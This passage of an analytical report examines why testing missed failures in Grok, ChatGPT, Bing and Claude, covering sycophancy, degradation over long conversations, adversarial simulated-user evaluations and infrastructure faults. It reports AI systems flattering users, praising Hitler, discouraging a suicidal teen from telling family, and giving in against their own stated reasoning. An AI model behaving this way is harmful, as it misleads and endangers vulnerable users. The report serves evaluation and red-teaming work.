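Testers also have to reproduce the earlier interactions that lead to a bad reply. xAI said the added lines made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already brought out in the same thread, including hate speech. A tester who sends single posts to a fresh copy of the bot would miss that. Tay may have been even harder to test, because if it learned from hostile users during the day, it could have given everyone else worse replies by the evening. Microsoft has not said how much Tay learned during those 16 hours.

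Engadget reports that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting, which fits poorly with the two-by-two account. Other posts in the thread may have triggered them, since the bot reads more than the request. Or the new instructions may sometimes have triggered them on their own, in which case a large enough test with ordinary posts could have caught the problem.

An ordinary question can also lead a model to pick up bad material from the web. A week later, xAI reported that when users asked Grok 4, its next model, for its surname, it searched the web and answered with the Nazi-themed name that @grok had given itself during the incident, which had since become a public joke. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded the notice on his blog. xAI responded by changing the instructions again. Such a change also needs testing because it can have side effects, as later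 changes to Claude's instructions did on the quality of its code.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone on Twitter or X could see the offensive posts and when each account stopped posting. Tay's prepared answers support Microsoft's claim that it had built filters. But nobody outside Microsoft could confirm its stress tests, or judge whether "coordinated attack" fairly described what happened to a bot that learned from strangers and repeated their words on request.

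xAI gave much more detail, but most of it still rests on the company's word. Its first statement, on 9 July, pointed somewhere else. As CBS News reported, xAI said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, and that feedback from users helped it update the model where training could be improved. Musk said the bot had been too compliant with users. Three days later, the company said the cause was independent of the language model. These statements can be reconciled, since instructions may expose a weakness that training left behind. But then the model was part of the problem too, because a model with stronger training against hate speech might have matched a user's tone without praising Hitler.

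xAI added that its other services using Grok models were unaffected. This fits its explanation without proving it, because those services did not have the added instructions and mostly did not have hostile public threads to read either. The 7 July change was also not the only recent one. *Musk makes grand promises about Grok 4* mentions an update on the Sunday evening, 6 July, which xAI's explanation passes over.

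The published instructions are useful evidence, but they show what the bot is told only if no other code adds lines before the model receives them. By xAI's account, other code did add lines on 7 July. The company's own quotations also vary slightly, since the phrase it quotes when explaining the tone problem does not appear in the list of instructions it says were added.

The biggest gap is that xAI has not said whether it ran its usual tests on the 7 July update. If it did, they missed the failure. xAI says it normally tests a new model alone, then connects it to @grok and red-teams the whole bot, including its instructions, against the range of personas found on X. This is close to the testing recommended in the table. On 21 July, the members of Congress asked what testing had preceded Grok's May and July updates, and whether it had shown any warning signs.

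In May, after Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised that nobody would be able to change the bot's instructions without review. Less than two months later, a software update changed the instructions. Restricting who can edit the instructions does not help much if other code can add to them, so reviews have to cover the final text that reaches the model.

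### Image editing, December 2025

A later Grok failure had less to do with an unforeseen combination. In August 2025, fifteen groups asked enforcement authorities to investigate Grok's image generator, which was then part of a separate app with some obstacles to using real photographs (Consumer Federation of America, *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, 2026). That December, xAI opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a lawsuit by Virginia (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026).

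Users began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs, including children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge from 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and says X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a New York Times count of 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41%, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

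It is still not publicly established what adversarial tests xAI ran before it opened the feature. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the act's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks before deployment, as EU law requires for features that significantly change a platform's risks. The British regulator Ofcom is examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content but had reached no finding by October 2026.

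Lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon make the more serious allegation that the company removed standard safeguards to win users (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). The company says it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If the states are right, more testing would not have prevented the harm, because the company had already chosen to accept it.

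xAI's fixes needed hostile testing as well. North Carolina's justice department said in January that the company's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images Grok produced. But *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) says Reuters later found that Grok would still make them even when the user said the person shown had not consented.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June, commits the company to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between those, it says xAI "may" run smaller evaluations after a model update, a serious incident or a change in use that materially increases risk. The July 2025 update was not a new model, and it became an incident only once the bot had failed. Under these rules, somebody would have had to suspect that a routine code change was risky before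 it qualified for a test, and even then the test would have been optional.

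## ChatGPT and personal advice: a failed update and long conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Unlike Grok's failure that July, which depended largely on hostile posts, this one arose when ordinary users asked for everyday help. More of them than before were asking about their own lives, and OpenAI's launch tests did not check whether ChatGPT was telling them what they wanted to hear.

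Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) traces it partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can lead it to put helpfulness ahead of accuracy.

### The update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

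In one easily mocked example of its flattery, ChatGPT told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI treated as a safety concern.

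OpenAI tests many small adjustments to a model separately, combines them and then evaluates the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

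A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores each reply by (1 − w)·A + w·B, where A comes from the main signal, B reflects what users tend to like, and w is the weight on B. An honest reply to a poor business plan gets A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, while a flattering one gets A = 0.6 and B = 0.9. These figures are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

| Weight on what users like (w) | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
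|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Honest |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

Two changes that each move 20% of the weight would pass if engineers tested them separately but fail together, because the switch comes at a weight of one third. The separate tests would give engineers no sign that the switch was close.

ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about a user, may have increased sycophancy for some people. OpenAI saw cases of this but had no evidence of a general effect. A tester with a new account would miss those cases.

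The problem remained after the rollback. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the late-March update, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Altman had also received emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI did not go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than the one before.

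### The checks before launch

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a new model on stored sets of test questions, covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The update did well, but the tests could not catch sycophancy because OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. The company's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update broke a written requirement that OpenAI had not turned into a launch test. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not brought their work into the launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so such a test was already technically possible.

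The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm that malicious users might do. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A chatbot that praises a well-meaning user's bad plan would pass most of these evaluations. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception mainly to track progress. The company reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, and it does not say whether anyone red-teamed this update.

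In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with other people's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning version, known internally as HH, was chosen because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to help train the model and then used them again to judge it, so if users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will pass the test.

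Only the expert testers noticed a problem. OpenAI's specialists talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and the difference affects how much blame falls on the tests and how much on the people who read the results.

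OpenAI launched an update with good scores even though a few experts had a bad feeling about it, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good.

The company also said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. This is input drift, and it made an old gap in the tests more serious. Praise for a plan to quit a job or cut off a relative can do far more damage than praise for a mediocre poem, but launch tests built around maths and coding give requests for personal advice almost no weight.

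### Would more user testing have caught it?

OpenAI's remedies included an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some updates before launch and give direct feedback. One objection is that users had already tried this update and liked it. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts, which would mean the experts had already given OpenAI the warning it needed.

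But users did spot the flattery soon after the full launch. The A/B test may have missed it because it gathered clicks and ratings, while the people who complained after launch explained in words what was wrong. The launch also reached far more people. If one user in 50,000 notices the flattery and complains in public, a test group of 100,000 would produce two complaints, which are easy to dismiss. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they would produce 10,000. OpenAI could plausibly have caught the problem by having a few hundred volunteers write about their experience and asking them specifically about flattery.

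A/B tests would be much less likely to catch harm to vulnerable users. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 would include 70 such users. If a new model doubled the share of them who got a harmful reply, from 5% to 10%, the expected number would rise from 3.5 to 7, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) states that bad replies in sensitive situations are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the live measurements have wide error bars.

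The people at risk might not complain, either. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who came back daily for many hours, and an A/B test that counts return visits would record them as a success. In its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, since these users might have reported high satisfaction for months. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it is a good reason not to treat growing use as proof that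 a model is healthy for its users.

### Why length is a separate condition

The rollback could not fix a second weakness, which depends on how long someone has been talking to the model. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March 2025 when he died by suicide that April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and finally gave him the kind of instructions OpenAI trains its models to withhold.

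OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), dated 26 August, acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a person first mentions suicide, yet after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. Long conversations can therefore cause failures in a version that nobody has changed. As the long-chat arithmetic in the opening section illustrated, failures can also increase because long chats become more common.

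A long conversation can be riskier for two reasons. It contains more replies, so at least one is more likely to be bad even if each has the same small chance of going wrong. Later replies may also be worse than early ones, because the model responds to everything said so far, including its own earlier concessions. OpenAI's statement about degradation concerns this second reason, but the company published no measurements with it.

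*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model gives in when a user refuses to accept a correct answer. A language model plays a confidently mistaken user and argues with the tested model for up to 25 turns. The conversations start from 100 questions with a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A conversation counts as a collapse when the tested model asserts the false belief or stereotype as a general truth. The table gives the share of conversations that had collapsed by each turn.

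| Model | False belief: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |

The false-belief figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly at the start. GPT-5.6 Terra had no stereotype failures in the first five turns but failed in a fifth of conversations by turn 25, so a five-turn test would have missed these failures. Tang and colleagues suspect that the models resist stereotypes better than false beliefs because safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, whereas no similar training teaches a model to hold on to a fact when someone keeps disputing it.

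On these results, much of the harm from longer conversations could come from the user having more chances to sway the model, and the results do not establish that each reply is riskier than the last. Of the 75 false-belief conversations in which GPT-5.6 Terra had not collapsed by the end of turn 5, 20 (27%) collapsed in the next five turns. Of the 55 that remained after turn 10, eight (15%) collapsed in the following five. The conversations about questions on which the model was easiest to sway probably collapsed first, which could hide a real decline in its resistance.

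*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical conversations with five models, provides better evidence of a decline. It found sycophancy in 6.99% of responses in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.53% in single-turn ones. These rates are shares of responses, so they should not rise just because a conversation is longer. The effect is not universal, though. Multi-turn rates ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed below 1% in both settings, to 14.12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B.

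Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreement a lie in its reasoning and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. A test of factual knowledge would therefore have missed most of these failures.

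### Bing's limit, and what a limit cannot do

Microsoft had encountered the problem two years before OpenAI's statement. In February 2023 it released a preview of a Bing chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. In long conversations the bot made threatening comments, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people would not encounter the tone problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

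TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* reports that 71% of users gave Bing's answers a thumbs-up that week. As with the GPT-4o update, users gave favourable ratings despite a serious fault, in Bing's case because the fault appeared in a small minority of conversations.

Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. At the end of each session, users had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six and said it intended to raise it further.

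The limit was crude, but it dealt with both effects of length and did not require anyone to understand the cause. It suited a search engine, but someone who is talking through a divorce or working on a long project needs the chatbot to remember what they said an hour ago. ChatGPT instead suggests a break during very long sessions, and people can ignore the suggestion.

A session limit also doesn't address risk that builds up over several conversations. A user may show signs of distress in one chat, then make a request in a later one that looks innocent by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about serious warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies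 across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Related training improved safe replies within one long conversation by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others.

OpenAI gives no starting levels, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It scored the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more than usual here because a mistaken note can affect conversations long after the one that produced it.

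### From fixed transcripts to simulated users

OpenAI's first tests for these problems, introduced in October 2025, used fixed conversations. The test sets covered emotional reliance and signs of psychosis, mania or delusions. The conversations were typically very long and already contained bad replies from earlier models. The model under test wrote the next reply, and language models graded it. The score was the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy.

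According to OpenAI, the version of GPT-5 Instant that ChatGPT used in August 2025 scored 25.1% on mental health by this measure, the October version scored 94.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 88.3%. The August score is surprisingly low for a model that OpenAI had presented as an improvement on GPT-4o, but OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also claimed that the October update was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, The Decoder reported. In the same month, Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory had helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was safer but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

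A fixed transcript tests only whether a model can recover from somebody else's mistakes. It doesn't show whether the model would have made those mistakes itself, or what a user would say next. Developers can also train successive models until they all score near the top. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) therefore introduced conversations in which an adversarial simulated user responds to what the model says, so two models that start from the same situation can have very different conversations.

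OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, used the same method. OpenAI does not say which model plays the user or how many turns the conversations last. The graders check every reply, while the older tests grade only the final one, and the score is the share of replies that comply with policy. The table compares the new models with two earlier versions of ChatGPT's default model. Its last row comes from OpenAI's separate test with fixed conversations.

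| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, simulated user | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Self-harm, fixed conversation | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |

Between the June version and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of replies that broke the self-harm policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a regression OpenAI called statistically significant. Results on the fixed test barely changed, so a company that relied on it would have missed the regression.

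The score doesn't show how the bad replies were distributed across conversations. If each conversation had 20 replies and bad replies occurred independently, about 88% of conversations would contain at least one. If the bad replies were concentrated in conversations where every reply was bad, only 9.9% of conversations would contain any. The share of conversations that go wrong is more useful than the score for judging the risk to a person in crisis.

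OpenAI released the models anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm during online experiments, and that it would keep monitoring and investigate the mismatch. It had said almost the same thing in March, when GPT-5.3 Instant also did worse on self-harm in offline tests but not online. In August it did not explain the earlier mismatch.

"No increase observed" is consistent with several explanations, which have very different implications for users. Adversarial simulated users may reach situations that few real people reach. The online experiments may have been too small to detect a rise in something so rare. ChatGPT's outer filters, which OpenAI leaves out of at least its fixed-conversation tests, may also have caught some of the bad replies.

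The decision fits poorly with OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block launches based on proxy measurements even when A/B results look good. The 2026 online experiments did check for harmful replies, whereas the 2025 A/B test mostly measured what people liked, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on self-harm than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI again relied on reassuring results from live use over a warning from a test designed to find problems.

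These scores are hard to compare across system cards. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on the self-harm simulation in the March card and 81.6% in the August one. OpenAI warns that it may have tested a later version of an older model, and that its graders, policies and test data change. GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.1% is close to GPT-5.3 Instant's March score but 8.5 points above its August score.

### How far to trust a simulated user

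Researchers simulate vulnerable people largely to avoid exposing real ones to harm, as *MHSafeEval* (2026) points out. Human red teamers can play vulnerable people, but *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) warns that they may settle on stereotyped strategies that do not carry over to real conversations. Simulated users can also hold thousands of conversations overnight.

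Tang and colleagues publish the kind of detail about their test that OpenAI leaves out. After each reply, a judge model scores how firmly the tested model still holds the correct position, from 4 (firm) to 0 (collapse). If the tested model has not collapsed, a simulated user reads the reply, picks one of 24 ways of arguing and writes a one-sentence challenge. The simulated user cannot see the score or the tested model's reasoning, must bring a new argument each time and may not give in. The tested model's position weakened after 44.3% of appeals to emotion, compared with 21.6% of plain disagreements. Someone who is upset and asking for reassurance may exert the same pressure without meaning to.

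Tang and colleagues also varied the simulated user. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% of false-belief conversations collapsed by turn 5 with the adaptive user, compared with 20% with a fixed script. When a weaker model played the user, collapses by turn 25 fell from 92% to 75%. So a low failure rate may reflect a poor simulated user rather than a robust model, and results from different simulators are not comparable. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gave its simulated user a persona and a hidden adversarial goal, but the evidence that adversarial guidance helped was inconclusive.

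A relentless simulated user may find failures that hardly any real user would encounter. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes the 25-turn arguments in *SPINE* as near-continuous cross-examination. The simulated user in *FIGS* sends only five messages, following a plan, a personal profile and a texting style. It may repeat a request, mention its own experience or gently push back. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead lets the simulated user be difficult in plausible ways but requires it to keep the goal of the original task.

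The realism of simulated users is hard to verify. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote the scenarios, and four of them read ten conversations to judge how much the simulated teenagers sounded like real ones. They didn't know which of two candidate simulators had produced each conversation. This is a sensible way to choose a simulator, but one that sounds like a teenager for a few messages may not behave like one over 20 exchanges. Training the simulator on real chats may help, though *DIAL* (2025) cautions that it can also copy the biases of the original data and so represent some groups badly.

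The grading is another source of doubt. In *SPINE*, Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the default simulated user and one of the models under test. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88. Platformer reports that the physicians and psychologists on OpenAI's panel also disagreed with each other when they reviewed replies to people in crisis, differing on whether a reply was desirable as much as 29% of the time. An automated grader can apply one standard consistently, but people still have to decide which standard it should apply.

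OpenAI measures whether the reply breaks its policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that this ignores whether the reply helps or harms the person, which is what he cares about most. A cold refusal followed by a hotline number may fully comply with the policy and still leave someone worse off. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score two things separately: whether the model sticks to the evidence, and whether it acknowledges what the user has said about their feelings and circumstances. Under sustained pressure, the eight models they tested tended either to yield or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive.

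Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found the safer GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. They also report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the new model was not connecting with people. OpenAI then let customers choose a personality, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Each choice changes the system's configuration, so a model that keeps behaving safely over a long conversation in one personality still needs testing in the others.

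## When the software around a model changes: Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers for several weeks in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic, its engineers had changed the software that delivers requests to the models, picks words from their output and gives them instructions. It said the models' weights, the numbers set during training, stayed the same both times, whereas OpenAI's failed update to ChatGPT had changed that model's weights.

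Anthropic published an engineering account of each episode: *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026). Each account describes three separate faults, at least two of which were active at the same time. The accounts contain far more technical detail than outsiders could have found themselves, so outsiders can check only parts of them.

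### Two faults on the servers

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Short requests sent there got worse answers. At first, the software misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the misrouted share reached 16%.

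The load-balancing change sent up to 20 times as much traffic to an existing fault without adding a new one. The failure rate in the opening section's example rose in much the same way when long chats became popular, but this time the operator had unintentionally changed the mix of traffic.

The problem affected a larger share of users than of requests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model reads and edits files and runs commands, so one job can take dozens of requests. If each of 50 independent requests has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, there is a 33% chance that at least one will be. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky": follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. A few users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. The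 error was much rarer on Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's, where the share was below 0.0004%.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belongs in the context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers rolled the change back on 2 September. Anthropic has not published how often it happened. A Thai word in an English answer is easier to recognise as a fault than slightly worse reasoning, which may have helped engineers find the problem within about a week.

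### The workaround that hid a compiler fault

The third fault came from a repair. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software keeps the most likely tokens, typically enough for their probabilities to add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one at random. At a setting called temperature zero, it should take the most likely token. The models are too big for one chip, so the software has to compare probabilities across tens of chips.

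Anthropic describes how the fault came to light:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the likeliest token at temperature zero. They added a workaround for that case.
2. They later traced the dropped token to a mismatch in precision. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two steps that should have agreed on the likeliest token could then disagree, and the token vanished.
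3. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they thought it had nothing left to do.
4. The workaround had in fact also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens. Engineers expected it to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. Because of the compiler fault, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could lose the likeliest token.

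Avižienis and colleagues would call the compiler fault dormant until step 3, when a correct repair to one part of the system activated it. In Sculley and colleagues' example of a corrected data feed, one error had also been compensating for another. Engineers know which symptom they wrote a workaround for, but they may not know what else the workaround prevents. Before removing it, they can run the new code with and without it under many conditions and compare the outputs. Any difference means the workaround still does something. A test for the original symptom may not help, because the new code can pass it and still contain the deeper fault.

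The fault was also very hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, usually depends on how busy the server is. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, but a fault like this could unintentionally make quality vary with traffic.

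Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5, its small model, and rolled back the new code there on 4 September. Users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so engineers rolled back the code on that model on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. They had used the approximate method for speed, but found that an exact method no longer slowed the servers much, so they switched to it.

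### Three changes to Claude Code

In 2026, the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. They did not affect programmers who sent requests directly to the models through Anthropic's programming interface, or API.

Claude Code has an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The default for Opus 4.6 was "high" at its February launch, and the model sometimes reasoned so long that the screen appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to "medium". Anthropic says its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at that setting, but it gives no figures. A message in the product explained the change, and most people kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and said it had made the wrong trade-off. However, Anthropic's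 *Changelog* (2026) lists the 7 April change only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people paying through the API or a cloud partner, so individual subscribers may have had to wait longer.

Anthropic also says that it never intentionally degrades its models. Strictly speaking, it had lowered a default setting and had not changed the model, but it knew that the new default gave slightly worse results, and people who never change their settings got those results.

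Anthropic made the second change, on 26 March, to save users money. The model keeps nothing between requests, so Claude Code resends the conversation each time, including the model's earlier reasoning. A cache makes the repeated text cheap to process, but it expires if the user is away for long. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning, only once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, because the cache would have expired by then anyway.

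A bug made the deletion happen on every turn for the rest of the session. When a programmer returned from a break, Claude could still see which files it had changed but no longer had its reasons for changing them. A message sent while Claude was using a tool could remove even its current reasoning. People reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Because the deletions kept altering the text, later requests also missed the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. The change was meant to reduce costs but probably increased them. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and has not published how many sessions it affected or how much worse they became.

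The third change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7. The model wrote at length, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Together with other changes to the instructions, this limit made the model's code worse.

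Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers found the problem only when they removed instructions one line at a time, as xAI had done with Grok, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many can be chance, but chance is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

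### Why the checks missed them

Before the 2025 faults, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary releases, in which a small group receives a new version before everyone else. Anthropic later concluded that its evaluations were too noisy. They also missed some damage because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, Claude may write a line with a syntax error, run the program, see the error message and correct the line. A benchmark that scores only the finished program counts this as a success, even though the mistake wasted the user's time.

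Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a fault adds a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and Claude repairs nine mistakes in ten. About 18% of tasks will contain a mistake, but only about 2% will fail because of one. The benchmark score falls by roughly two points, too little to detect without a large sample, even though users have reason to complain about nearly a fifth of their tasks.

Canary releases have trouble catching rare faults for a similar reason. If 1% of a million requests go to the canary group and a routing fault affects 0.8% of those, only 80 requests are affected, and some of the answers will still look acceptable. A load-balancing change on 29 August did most to spread the 2025 routing fault. It came more than three weeks after the original change, long after any trial of that change would have ended. Negative reports jumped the same day, but engineers did not immediately connect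 them to the load-balancing change.

In 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code gave false reassurance because many staff had a different version from the public. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug hard to reproduce. A separate change to the way Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The code had also passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, but a test without an hour's pause would never trigger the bug.

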